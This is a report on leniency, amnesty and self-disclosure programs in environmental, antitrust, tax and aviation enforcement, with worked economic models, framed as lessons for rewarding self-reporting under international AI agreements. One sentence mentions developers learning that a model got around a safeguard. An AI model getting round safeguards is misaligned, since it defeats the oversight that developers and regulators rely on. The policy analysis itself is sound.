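# Leniency and amnesty programs as models for rewarding self-reporting in international AI agreements

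## What is a leniency program?

A leniency program is a standing rule that reduces the penalty for an offender who reports its own violation and cooperates with the authority. The best-known programs belong to competition authorities, which use them against cartels, the secret agreements in which rival firms fix prices or divide up customers. Environmental agencies, tax administrations, export control offices and criminal prosecutors run similar programs. The strongest form of leniency is immunity, where the reporter receives no penalty or is not prosecuted.

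A chemical company might discover in an internal audit that one of its plants has stored hazardous waste for two years without the required permit. Nobody outside the company knows. The company can quietly apply for the permit and hope that no inspector reads the old records, or it can admit the violation to the regulator in writing. Without a leniency program, admitting it looks like the worse choice, because a confession makes a penalty that was only possible close to certain.

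In the United States, this company could use the Audit Policy of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency divides a civil penalty into a "gravity" part, based on the severity of the violation, and a part that recovers what the violator gained by not complying. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity part, though the agency may still collect the gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gravity part is $300,000 and that the company saved $100,000 by not building proper storage. If inspectors find the violation, the company owes $400,000. If it reports the violation and meets every condition, it owes at most $100,000. If it meets every condition except that it found the violation by chance rather than through an audit or compliance system, the agency cuts the gravity part by 75 percent and the company owes at most $175,000.

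The company must report a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it. Discovery occurs as soon as any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so the 21 days can start long before the legal department has finished investigating. In most cases the company must also correct the violation within 60 days of discovery.

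### The terms of the bargain

Authorities can offer more than a smaller fine. In the United States, cartel members can go to prison, so the main reward for reporting is freedom from prosecution. Under *Criminal Enforcement*, the antitrust chapter of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) manual for prosecutors, a company that reports a cartel before any investigation has begun and meets the other conditions faces no criminal charges. Neither do its current directors, officers and employees, provided that they cooperate too. Covering them makes practical sense because the managers who decide whether the company confesses may otherwise stand trial themselves. Prosecutors outside antitrust make similar offers, though some have rarely had to honor one. In spring 2025, DOJ's National Security Division declined to prosecute a NASA contractor that had disclosed export control violations by an employee,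 which was only the second such decision under the division's policy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Update on Voluntary Disclosure Programmes* (2015), a guide to tax programs in 47 countries, lists confidentiality among the main concerns of taxpayers who are considering coming forward. They fear for their reputations and sometimes for their personal security. A confession that becomes public can also lead to private lawsuits and foreign prosecutions, and a discount on the official fine does not cover those costs. Authorities do not always grant secrecy. Under DOJ's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, which a broader policy has since replaced, prosecutors made public every decision not to charge a company that had come forward.

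A company that searches hard for its own violations collects evidence against itself, so its lawyers may reasonably advise it to search less hard. An audit privilege removes that worry by keeping internal compliance audit documents out of legal proceedings. EPA makes a weaker promise, that it will not routinely request audit reports to start enforcement investigations. It can still request a report when it has another reason to.

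In return, the authority expects information that it did not already have. EPA gives no credit if a regulator would probably have identified the violation anyway, through its own investigation or a tip from a third party. DOJ's antitrust prosecutors grant their fullest protection only if they have not heard about the cartel from another source. They also require a confession that is "truly a corporate act" rather than isolated admissions by individual employees. The offender also has to repair the damage. EPA requires it to correct the violation and take steps to prevent a recurrence, while DOJ requires it to use best efforts to pay restitution to the injured parties and improve its compliance program. Cooperation continues for a long time, because DOJ normally issues its final leniency letter only after it has finished the investigation and any prosecutions that follow. Until then, an applicant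 may have only a conditional promise.

Some offenders cannot qualify even if they confess promptly. EPA excludes companies that committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within the past three years, as well as violations that caused serious actual harm. DOJ's antitrust program excludes any company that coerced others into the cartel or was clearly its leader.

The OECD guide says that people who come forward should pay more than if they had complied from the start, but less than evaders whom the authority catches. If confessors ended up better off than honest competitors, the program would encourage people to offend first and confess later. EPA's two-part penalty can produce this ranking, since the agency forgives the punishment but may still take back the profit. DOJ's 2025 policy worked in much the same way, because a company that escaped prosecution still had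 to surrender its gains and compensate its victims.

A good confession gives the authority both news of a violation and the evidence to prove it. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, reports broad agreement among competition specialists on what a successful program needs. Its terms must be clear, the authority must commit to using little discretion, and the firm must commit to cooperating fully. Confidentiality, coordination between authorities, and a suitable legal and business culture also help. Finally, there must be a credible threat that the authority would detect the violation without a confession. This threat is probably the hardest of these conditions to create by drafting the program well.

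### Standing programs and one-time amnesties

The chemical company could use EPA's policy this year or in five years. An amnesty, by contrast, is an offer to forgive past violations that offenders declare before a deadline. These terms are not used consistently. DOJ's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, an antitrust document that the department has since rescinded, uses "corporate amnesty" and "corporate immunity" as other names for the standing program. Tax specialists often reserve "amnesty" for a program that waives some of the tax itself as well as the penalties.

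Tax authorities have used both permanent and temporary programs. Canada has long let taxpayers correct past returns at any time without penalty or prosecution. In 2014, Australia launched Project DO IT, which it advertised as a "never-to-be-repeated" chance to declare offshore income. The United States ran a permanent program alongside several short ones and made each short offer less generous than the one before, so taxpayers could see that waiting would cost them more.

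A deadline for voluntary disclosure works best when the risk of detection will really rise after it passes. By 2015, many governments had agreed to begin exchanging bank account data automatically in 2017 or 2018, and the OECD described the time left as, in many instances, the last window to come forward voluntarily. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US tax agency, notes researchers' suggestion that a government stepping up enforcement may speed the gains in compliance by offering a limited amnesty at the same time. But International Monetary Fund research cited in the OECD guide suggests that each successive stand-alone amnesty can bring in less revenue and that a series of them may damage compliance overall. A likely reason is that taxpayers learn to wait for the next one.

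### Forgiving a penalty and shielding a report

The promises described so far concern the penalty. An authority can instead promise not to use the report itself as evidence, which protects against a different danger.

US aviation combines them. Pilots and others can report hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The space agency NASA runs the system as an independent third party, removing identifying details from the reports and passing on the safety lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots and can fine them or act against their licenses, pays for it.

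Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace and files a report. Under the rules in FAA (2021), the regulator may not use her report, or anything derived from it, in any enforcement action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The regulator can still punish the violation using independent evidence, such as a radar record of the flight.

The penalty waiver applies at that point. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, lists its conditions. Among other things, the violation must not have involved a crime or an accident, the regulator must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of the date when she should have known about it. A pilot who meets the conditions avoids the sanction. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA),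 she remains eligible even if the regulator learned of the event before she filed. EPA and the antitrust prosecutors would be much less forgiving on that point, probably because they want to learn of violations they would have missed, while the aviation system collects lessons about hazards, which are just as useful when a controller has already seen the mistake.

A safe harbor is a legal promise that conduct meeting set conditions, such as prompt reporting, will not be punished. A party considering self-reporting should check what the promise covers, because waiving a fine does not by itself keep a confession out of a private lawsuit, and barring the use of a report as evidence does not prevent an authority from acting on other evidence.

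### Breaches, accidents and near misses

The word "incident" often covers three kinds of event, and leniency suits some better than others. The missing waste permit at the chemical plant is a breach because the company broke a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Suppose instead that the plant has all its permits, but a drum cracks because of a flaw that no required inspection could have revealed. If waste runs into a river, the plant has had an accident without a breach. If a worker spots the crack and moves the drum before anything leaks, the plant has had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

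Leniency applies directly only to breaches, because only a breach carries a penalty that the authority can reduce. A company may still hesitate to report the cracked drum, even though the crack is not a breach. Inspectors who come to look at it may also read the storage records and find an unrelated violation, the plant manager may lose her job, or the neighbors may sue. If the company fears that a report will expose a breach, leniency for that breach can help. A smaller fine doesn't protect anyone from blame, so people who fear blame need confidentiality or a rule that the report can't be used against them.

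Existing programs tend to withdraw protection as the harm grows. EPA, for example, excludes serious harm. In aviation, FAA's *Business Rules* for the reporting system require staff to forward any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and any report of a crime to the regulator and DOJ. This makes some sense. A crash is hard to hide, so the authority has less need to reward people for reporting it, and victims expect someone to be held responsible. Antitrust law is an exception. Cartels take money from their customers, but DOJ still grants the first member to confess freedom from prosecution if it tries to repay them, because cartels are secret and without a confession prosecutors might never learn that anyone was harmed.

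### Voluntary disclosure and the duty to report

Companies in the United States usually have no legal duty to report their own possible offenses to the authorities (Warin, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Reporting to the Authorities and Other Disclosure Obligations*). A report that an offender makes without such a duty, and before the authority has learned of the violation, is called a voluntary self-disclosure.

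American prosecutors apply the second half of that definition strictly. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, a DOJ press release from March 2026, announced a single policy for corporate crime outside antitrust, under which a company that discloses, cooperates and remedies the wrong will not be prosecuted unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. According to the National Law Review, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company had no preexisting obligation to report. An earlier DOJ policy gave regulations, contracts and previous settlements with the department as examples of sources of such an obligation. EPA instead requires that the *discovery* be voluntary, and excludes violations found through monitoring the law already required. A company legally required to report in fewer than 21 days can apparently still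 qualify if it meets the shorter deadline.

Rewarding self-reporting can be useful even where the law already requires it, because the authority still has to find out when somebody breaks the duty to report. If the chemical company had a duty to report its missing permit, staying silent would be a second offense, but an inspector would be no more likely to discover either one. Obeying the duty would still mean giving the authority evidence of the original violation, so a company that has already hidden that violation may well decide to stay silent.

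The 2026 policy leaves room for a smaller reward in such cases. If a company cooperates fully and repairs the wrong, but its report does not qualify as voluntary, it can still receive an agreement not to prosecute and a penalty reduction of 50 to 75 percent, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. (Confusingly, prosecutors call these "near miss" cases, which has nothing to do with near misses in the safety sense.)

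An authority can also discourage silence without requiring firms to report violations. *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule from the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a firm's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation an aggravating factor, a circumstance that can raise the penalty. Before the change, a firm that kept quiet about such a violation it had found lost only the discount for disclosing it, but now it also risks a higher penalty if the agency finds out.

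These choices matter for AI because developers are often the first to know when a powerful system has misbehaved, as several incidents in 2026 showed, and outsiders have few ways to find out. The self-reporting party could be a developer whose model got around a safeguard, or a state that learns that a company on its territory has trained a system beyond a limit agreed with other countries. Leniency is harder to apply to states, because there is usually no prosecutor who could fine them and offer to reduce the fine.

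## When does it pay to confess?

An offender who considers confessing chooses between a smaller penalty that is certain and a larger one that may never come. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and later economists have extended their model. In the model, an authority examines people at random, and each examination reveals whether the person has committed a harmful act. An offender who reports the act pays a reduced fine and escapes examination. One who stays silent pays the full fine if examined and nothing otherwise.

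Call the reduced fine r, the full fine s and the detection probability p. Silence costs ps on average, so an offender who cares only about the average cost will report if

r ≤ ps

If the full fine is 100 and the probability of detection is 0.2, a violator who stays silent pays 20 on average. Confessing therefore saves money only if the reduced fine is below 20.

A fine of 19 is a discount of 81 percent. The discount has to be that large because an offender who keeps quiet will probably get away with it. If the authority already had enough evidence to make the detection probability 0.9, a fine of 89 would be low enough to induce a confession. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that many real programs offer too small a discount, since it is often modest even where silent offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment.

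### How the model keeps deterrence the same

People decide whether to offend before they decide whether to report. In the model, they offend if they would gain at least as much as the act will cost them. The act costs 20 on average without a leniency program, and 20 for certain with a reduced fine of 20. The reduced fine therefore doesn't change who offends. Someone who would gain 25 offends in both cases, and someone who would gain 15 refrains in both. A real authority would set the fine slightly below 20 to make reporting the better option, but this would tempt only the few people whose gain falls between the reduced fine and 20.

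The authority saves money because it no longer has to look for the people who have confessed. Suppose it oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of them break the rules, and each examination costs 10. Without the program, it examines 200 companies at a cost of 2,000 and collects about 2,000 in fines from the 20 offenders it finds. With the program, all 100 offenders report and pay 20 each, again 2,000 in total. The authority then examines a fifth of the remaining 900 companies, at a cost of 1,800. It deters the same companies and collects the same fines for 200 less.

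Malik analyzed self-reporting independently of Kaplow and Shavell, in a 1993 paper on pollution that occurs partly by chance. According to *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021), both analyses show that self-reporting can secure a given level of compliance at a lower cost.

The saving in the example is only a tenth, because only a tenth of the companies offend. The authority has to go on examining the others at the old rate. If it stopped, next year's offenders would risk nothing by staying silent and would have no reason to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare such an agency to a peacetime army, which costs money even if nobody attacks. Self-reporting saves much more when the authority knows that someone has broken the law but not who, because one confession ends the search. It saves little when officers can watch a whole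 population at once, as traffic police do.

Reports also take work to process. The authority in the example used to collect fines from 20 offenders and now collects them from 100. If each of the 80 extra payments cost more than 2.5 to handle, the program would lose money. This may be one reason police forces don't ask drivers to report their own illegal left turns.

Reporting has a second advantage for people who dislike risk, because it replaces a one-in-five chance of losing 100 with a fixed payment. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in a working paper of the same title, show that the authority can share in this benefit. A cautious offender might pay 25 to avoid that risk, so the authority can charge 25 and still receive the report. The offender is no worse off than if he had taken the risk, deterrence stays the same, and the authority collects 5 more than the expected loss of 20.

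In the basic model every offender confesses, but in practice some do not. Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount may be too small, or offenders may underestimate their chance of being caught or not realize that they have broken a rule. Some also know that their violation is unusually hard to find. A company with a one-in-twenty chance of detection will report only if the fine for reporting is 5 or less, so a fine of 19 will mostly attract offenders whom the authority was more likely to catch anyway. This is a serious limitation if a program is meant to uncover well-hidden violations.

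### When a smaller fine is not enough

In the model, the penalty is the only cost of confessing. In practice, a confession may also bring follow-on costs, such as private lawsuits, foreign prosecutions and a damaged reputation. Suppose these come to 30 whenever the violation becomes known, whether through a confession or an inspection. Silence then costs 0.2 × 130 = 26 on average, while confessing costs 30 even if the authority waives the whole fine. Full immunity is therefore not enough, and the authority would have to pay the offender 4 to get a report.

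With L for the follow-on costs, the offender reports if

r + L ≤ p(s + L)

which is the same as r ≤ ps − (1 − p)L. A confessor bears the follow-on costs for certain, while a silent offender bears them only if the authority finds the violation. The less likely detection is, the more this difference matters. With a full fine of 100 and a detection probability of 0.2, immunity stops working once the follow-on costs exceed 25.

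An authority can respond by improving detection, raising the fine for those who stay silent, or protecting confessors from the follow-on costs. The table applies each remedy separately to the same example.

| Situation | Average cost of silence | Follow-on costs of confessing | Highest fine that draws a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-on costs | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Follow-on costs of 30 | 0.2 × 130 = 26 | 30 | None, even with immunity |
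| Detection probability rises to 0.3 | 0.3 × 130 = 39 | 30 | 9 |
| Fine for silence rises to 150 | 0.2 × 180 = 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Confessors' follow-on costs fall to 10 | 0.2 × 130 = 26 | 10 | 16 |

Better detection is the most dependable remedy because it increases every risk of staying silent, including the risk of lawsuits. The probability of detection needs to rise only to about 0.23 for immunity to work. Better detection is also likely to be the most expensive remedy if the authority has to hire inspectors, although in a cartel some of the risk exists without any spending by the authority, since any member may confess first.

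An authority can easily announce a higher fine for silence. The US export control agency took a step in this direction when it began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. But an authority cannot raise fines indefinitely. The offender may be unable to pay, and an international body may have no means of fining a state. A very high fine also falls on companies that stayed silent only because they did not know about the violation.

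Protection from follow-on costs deals with the obstacle directly, but it may shift some of those costs to others. If a confessor no longer has to compensate its victims in full, the victims bear part of the loss. The authority may also lack the power to offer such protection, because it usually cannot bind a foreign prosecutor and can do little about a damaged reputation beyond keeping the report confidential. Any protection it can offer works best if it covers only those who confess. If follow-on costs fell to 10 for everyone, the cost of silence would also fall, to 22, and the highest workable fine would drop from 16 to 12.

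### Early repair and trust in the promise

An early report can reduce the harm from a violation, as well as save inspectors' time. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, considers violations whose harm a company can still reduce by cleaning up. Companies that stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them, whereas those that report always carry out any repair that is worth its cost. If ten factories have leaking tanks and the detection probability is 0.2, the authority will get two leaks repaired on average when no factory reports, but can get all ten repaired when every factory does.

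This strengthens the case for leniency wherever damage grows with time. An authority might reasonably accept a smaller fine, and even slightly weaker deterrence, to learn of a leak in time to stop it. Innes adds that when violators report, the government can threaten companies that stay silent with stiffer penalties at no extra cost, and so achieve the same deterrence with less enforcement. In his later work, as Rablen and Samuel describe it, companies that have the option of reporting also spend less on hiding their violations.

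A discount alone does not make a company report quickly. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a model by a researcher named Sun in which a regulator pays companies a subsidy for disclosing violations. The subsidy shrinks with every day since the last inspection, so a company that waits to report receives less. Sun assumes that violations are unpredictable and that only the company knows about them at first.

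These arguments depend on the authority keeping its word. Once a confession has given it the evidence, it may be tempted to demand the full fine. Suppose an offender is offered a fine of 19 instead of 100, with a detection probability of 0.2 and no follow-on costs. If he sees even a 2 percent chance that the authority will break its promise, confessing costs him 0.98 × 19 + 0.02 × 100 = 20.6 on average, compared with 20 for staying silent, so he stays silent. If the offer is 10, he can tolerate a chance of betrayal of up to 11 percent. An authority that offenders do not fully trust therefore has to offer much larger discounts than one with a reliable record. Clear rules that leave officials little discretion can partly substitute for a larger discount.

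### Does leniency encourage the offence?

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, leniency leads more people to offend, as critics warn, only if the authority reduces the fine by more than it needs to induce confession. If the expected fine for staying silent is 20 and the authority charges confessors 10, people who stand to gain between 10 and 20 will start to offend. But a real authority does not know the detection probability exactly, so it may set the reduced fine too high and receive no reports, or too low and encourage violations.

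The authority may also change how often it inspects once a program is running. Rablen and Samuel study a regulator that chooses its inspection rate to maximize total welfare in an industry where firms compete in output. Self-reporting always raises welfare in their model, but compliance can go up or down. If inspections cost the same for firms of any size, self-reporting under the best policy raises compliance in competitive markets and lowers it in concentrated ones. If larger firms cost more to inspect, the pattern reverses. A regulator can therefore offer leniency without changing deterrence, but one that cares about costs may choose a different level of deterrence.

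A more troubling version of the objection concerns offenders who wait to see how risky their offence becomes. Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, models people who hide money abroad without knowing whether the tax authority will later obtain better information, for example by buying customer data from a bank employee. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman owes 100 in tax and would pay 250 in tax and fines if the authority caught her. There is a 50% chance of a leak, and her chance of being caught is 10% without a leak and 80% with one. Evading the tax would therefore cost her an average of 25 without a leak and 200 with one, or 112.5 overall. Since the tax is only 100, she pays it.

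Now suppose the government accepts voluntary disclosures for 120, the tax plus a fine of 20. The woman can hide the money, wait, and disclose only if she hears of a leak before the authority begins to investigate her. Her average cost falls to (25 + 120) ÷ 2 = 72.5, so evasion becomes the better choice. Charging confessors more than honest taxpayers, as the OECD advises, is evidently not enough to prevent this.

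The mistake in this example is keeping the price of disclosure the same after a leak. Staying silent would then cost the woman 200, so the government could charge almost that much and still receive the disclosure. Evasion would cost nearly 112.5 on average, so she would pay her tax. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), which presents Langenmayr's findings for a general audience, recommends that governments consider raising the fine for disclosed evasion when they expect detection to improve.

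Tax disclosure also differs from Kaplow and Shavell's basic model in that the confessor has to hand back what he gained. Someone who evaded tax because he judged the risk worth taking has no reason to give the money back until the risk changes. The same should be true of environmental and corporate programs that recover the profit from a violation. Early reports to these programs will probably come mainly from companies that broke a rule by mistake, or whose managers have just discovered what an employee did. A company that broke the rule deliberately will tend to wait until detection becomes more likely.

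### Evidence from tax disclosure programs

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened its first Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Program in 2009 for people with undeclared money abroad. Participants received reduced penalties and a promise that the government would not prosecute them, according to Accounting Today's *The IRS is taking off its velvet gloves for offshore holdings*. By the time the IRS announced that it would close the last of these programs, more than 56,000 taxpayers had used them and paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties (IRS 2018), an average of nearly $200,000 each.

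The threat of detection was growing during these years. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act pushed foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans, and the agency's criminal investigators indicted 1,545 taxpayers for violations connected with international activities. These pressures probably explain many of the disclosures, but the IRS totals don't separate the effect of the threat from that of the discount, or show how much of the $11.1 billion the agency would have collected anyway.

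Disclosures peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017, even though the agency was receiving more information from third parties. Perhaps most people willing to come forward had already done so. Others may have used a separate procedure that helped about 65,000 taxpayers who might not have known about their obligations.

Langenmayr tested whether the 2009 program also encouraged tax evasion and concluded that it did. She compared American deposits in offshore banking centers with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other countries' deposits used to estimate what Americans would have deposited without the program. Deposits are an imperfect measure of evasion, since people can hold money abroad legally, but her result is still direct evidence for the objection that leniency can encourage evasion.

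Langenmayr nevertheless finds a case for disclosure programs if the government's aim is revenue. Tracing hidden accounts through uncooperative foreign banks is expensive, whereas the account holder can ask the bank for the records. In her model, this saving can outweigh the tax lost to extra evasion, and a survey of German tax offices supported her view that such costs are important. From 2010, Germany bought data on a large scale from former employees of banks in tax havens, which suddenly increased the risk of detection. She used these increases to estimate that one voluntary disclosure brought in about €38,000 to €51,000 on average. A government that cares mainly about preventing the offence would find this case less persuasive, especially if the offence does harm that money cannot undo.

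Short amnesties have a weaker record. According to Langenmayr's review of the literature, they usually last about three months and impose no fine, and they often admit people already under investigation and accept partial confessions. Stella predicted in 1991 that such amnesties were unlikely to raise additional revenue, and Alm and Beck confirmed this in 1993 by studying revenue over time. The generous terms may be part of the reason, because a government gains little from forgiving someone it is about to catch. Repeated amnesties probably do even worse, as the International Monetary Fund's research suggests.

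### Why a company may prefer not to know

A company can report only the violations it has found, and it may have good reasons not to look for them. Pfaff and Sanchirico recount how the Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions, and disclosed the results. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the company's review.

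When a company investigates itself, it leaves documents behind, and employees learn about the problem and may talk. Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which a violation has a 15 percent chance of being detected if the company has not investigated itself and a 30 percent chance if it has. With a fine of 100, the violation costs the company 15 on average if it doesn't investigate and 30 if it investigates but does nothing. If it investigates and makes a repair for 20, it avoids the fine but is still worse off than if it had not investigated, even if the investigation was free.

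Leniency can remove this penalty on knowledge if the authority also raises the fine for undisclosed violations. Suppose a violation does harm worth 30, and the authority charges the company 30 if it discloses the violation and 200 if the authority finds it on its own. A company that never looks faces an average cost of 0.15 × 200 = 30. A company that looks and stays silent faces an average cost of 60, so it would do better to disclose for 30, and better still to make the repair for 20. Looking therefore saves the company 10, and it will investigate if the investigation costs less than that.

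Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose a method that does not depend on disclosure. An authority could impose a smaller fine when it proves a violation with a company's own investigation records, since the records suggest that the company was at least looking. In their example, the authority has a revealing document in 70 percent of the cases where it catches a company that investigated, and in 20 percent of the cases where it catches one that did not. For a harm of 30, a fine of 40 with such a document and 240 without one would give both kinds of company an expected fine of 30, so investigating would no longer raise it.

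Both methods require the authority to know how much an investigation changes the chance of detection, which it could only estimate. Another weakness of disclosure is that the company chooses what to reveal. It might report its minor violations but not its worst ones, hoping that inspectors will then leave it alone. A company that suspects a serious violation but has not investigated might even invent a moderate one to distract the authority.

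## How does antitrust leniency set cartel members against each other?

A company that breaks a rule alone can try to keep it secret, but a cartel member has to share the secret with its competitors. Cartel members may agree to fix prices, divide up customers, limit output or rig bids. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has also granted leniency in cases involving less direct coordination, such as one where banana suppliers discussed the factors behind their weekly reference prices.

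A cartel's agreement is illegal, so its members can't ask a court to enforce it. Instead, they have to meet, compare sales figures and check that nobody is secretly undercutting the agreed price. This leaves each member with evidence against the others, in the form of emails, notes and employees who could testify. A leniency program offers immunity to the first member to hand over this evidence.

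### The race to report

Suppose two firms run a cartel, and each must decide whether to report it without knowing what the other will do. The fine is 100. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 20, its future profit from the cartel minus the expected fine. If one firm reports alone, it receives immunity and ends up with 0, while the other loses 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose 50.

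| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays silent | 20 | −100 |
| Firm reports | 0 | −50 |

Call the chance that the partner reports q. Silence is then worth 20(1 − q) − 100q on average, or 20 − 120q, and reporting is worth −50q. Silence is the better choice only if

20 − 120q > −50q

which means that q must be below 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the firm puts the chance at 20 percent, silence costs it 4 on average and reporting costs 10, so it stays silent. At 40 percent, silence costs 28 and reporting costs 20, so it reports.

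The firm can do better by reporting even if it believes its partner will probably stay loyal. The partner has the same incentives, so a firm that merely thinks its partner is nervous has reason to become nervous too. The European Commission's page *Leniency* lists this effect among the program's benefits, since the program can create "distrust and suspicion among cartel members".

The US government compares leniency to the prisoner's dilemma in a note published as the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). In that game, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The firms in the table face a slightly different choice, because a firm that fully trusts its partner to stay silent expects to earn 20 by doing the same and nothing by confessing. A cartel whose members trust each other can therefore survive a leniency program.

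A higher risk of detection makes that trust harder to sustain. Suppose the 20 is a future profit of 40 minus a 0.2 chance of paying the fine of 100. If the detection probability rises to 0.3, joint silence is worth only 10, and a firm should report once it sees more than a one-in-six chance that its partner will. Above 0.4, the expected fine exceeds the profit. Each firm then does better by reporting, no matter what its partner does, and the game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. The OECD note therefore recommends adding "more players to the game", such as customers, suppliers and former employees who might complain to the authority.

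### The American rules

DOJ's Antitrust Division introduced its leniency program in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993, as Hammond and Barnett (2008) recount in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program*. Under the original program, prosecutors had discretion over whether to grant leniency, and firms could not qualify once an investigation had begun. Under the 1993 policy, a firm that met the conditions before an investigation began was assured of immunity, as were employees who confessed along with it. DOJ also added a second route to leniency for firms that came forward after an investigation had begun.

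Prosecutors now call these routes Type A and Type B. Type A fully protects firms that report before prosecutors have heard of the cartel. Under Type B, the firm must be the first to qualify, and the division must not yet have evidence likely to produce a "sustainable conviction" against it. A firm that waits for an investigation can therefore lose its chance if a partner qualifies first or investigators gather enough evidence. The Department of Justice has sole discretion to judge the evidence. It must also find that leniency would not be unfair to others, considering the firm's role, its criminal history and when it applied. Managers receive less protection than under Type A, because prosecutors will consider sparing them but don't promise to.

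A company may also be competing with its own employees to report first. An employee who reports before an investigation begins can receive leniency individually. The employer can then no longer use Type A leniency, because the Antitrust Division has already heard about the cartel from another source.

A company needs time to search its files and interview employees, and a rival could apply for leniency in the meantime. A marker holds the company's place in the queue while it investigates. To get one, the company's lawyer must name the client, report that it has found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the conduct and the industry well enough for prosecutors to check whether leniency is still available. No other applicant can then get a marker for the same conspiracy. Once the company has supplied enough information, the next step is a conditional leniency letter.

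Private lawsuits remained a serious deterrent to confessing. In the United States, a cartel's customers can normally claim three times their losses and collect the whole amount from any one member. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) limits a leniency recipient's liability to the actual damage from its own sales if it cooperates satisfactorily with the plaintiffs. For example, if two firms each overcharged their customers by $10 million, they would together owe $60 million, and the customers could demand all of it from either firm. If one firm qualified under ACPERA, it would owe only $10 million, and its partner would remain liable for the rest.

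ACPERA reduces liability only for cartel members that confess. A theoretical paper by Buccirossi and colleagues (2020) supports this approach. According to *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, a research survey by Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023), private damages claims make leniency more effective in the paper's model if the law minimizes the whistleblower's liability and the antitrust authority shares all its evidence with the claimants.

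*Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* (2022) announced that DOJ would now require a company seeking leniency to report the cartel promptly after discovering it and to take steps to prevent another. A company counts as having discovered the cartel when its authoritative legal representative, such as its general counsel, learns of the misconduct. Previously, the company had to stop taking part promptly but could delay its confession. It no longer has to leave the cartel at once, which gives prosecutors a chance to collect evidence while the conspiracy is still running.

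The promptness rule makes it dangerous for a company to keep quiet until a partner seems likely to confess. But a company that has already waited too long has much less reason to come forward. The rules may change again. In September 2025, Omeed Assefi, a senior DOJ official, said he expected "material changes to the leniency program" before he left the division (Wilts, 2025, *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program*).

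### The European rules

The European Commission fines companies but can't imprison their managers, so its program offers relief from fines. The first version, the *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996), offered a reduction of "at least 75%" to the first firm to provide decisive evidence before an investigation, but didn't guarantee full immunity. If an inspection had already taken place without producing enough evidence, the first firm to provide it could get 50 to 75 percent. Others that cooperated could get 10 to 50 percent. The Commission settled the reduction only in its final decision, so a firm had to confess before it knew how much relief it would get. That decision also named the firm and described its part in the cartel, which helped customers who wanted to sue.

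This uncertainty strongly affects the race to report. If the sole reporter in the two-firm example received a 75 percent discount, it would lose 25 instead of nothing. If both firms reported, the first to do so would also pay 25, so each would expect to lose 62.5. Each firm would then do better to stay silent until the chance of the other reporting reached about 55 percent, compared with 29 percent under full immunity.

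In 2002, the European Commission promised total immunity to the first company to submit evidence on a cartel that was "unknown to, or unproved by" its officials (European Commission, 2002). It also stopped excluding firms from immunity for having instigated the cartel or played a determining role in it. The American program still excludes a clear leader. This can reduce the pressure to confess quickly, though it seems fair. If only one of two firms can qualify for immunity, that firm has little reason to fear that its partner will confess first.

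The 2002 notice set fixed ranges for reducing later applicants' fines, and these ranges still apply. The first to provide evidence of "significant added value" gets 30 to 50 percent off its fine, the next gets 20 to 30 percent, and the others get up to 20 percent. Evidence has significant added value if it strengthens the Commission's ability to prove the cartel.

The 2006 notice, which remains in force, introduced a marker for immunity applicants, as the Commission announced in *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels* (2006). It also clarified what information applicants had to supply and created a procedure to protect their statements, since a confession written for the Commission would be very useful to a customer seeking damages. A 2014 directive bars courts in the EU from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements in damages cases.

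An applicant has to keep its application secret from the rest of the cartel, because a warning gives the other members time to destroy evidence. Deltafina, a company in the Italian raw tobacco cartel, received conditional immunity but told other members that it had applied before the Commission carried out its surprise inspections. Dundas & Wilson's *General Court Upholds Withdrawal Of Immunity For Disclosing Application* (2011) reports that the EU's General Court upheld Deltafina's fine that year.

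### Second place and second cartels

The American program grants leniency only to the first firm to confess, while the European one also discounts the fines of firms that confess later. Those firms can corroborate the first confession and fill gaps in it, but the discounts also mean that a firm loses less by not confessing first.

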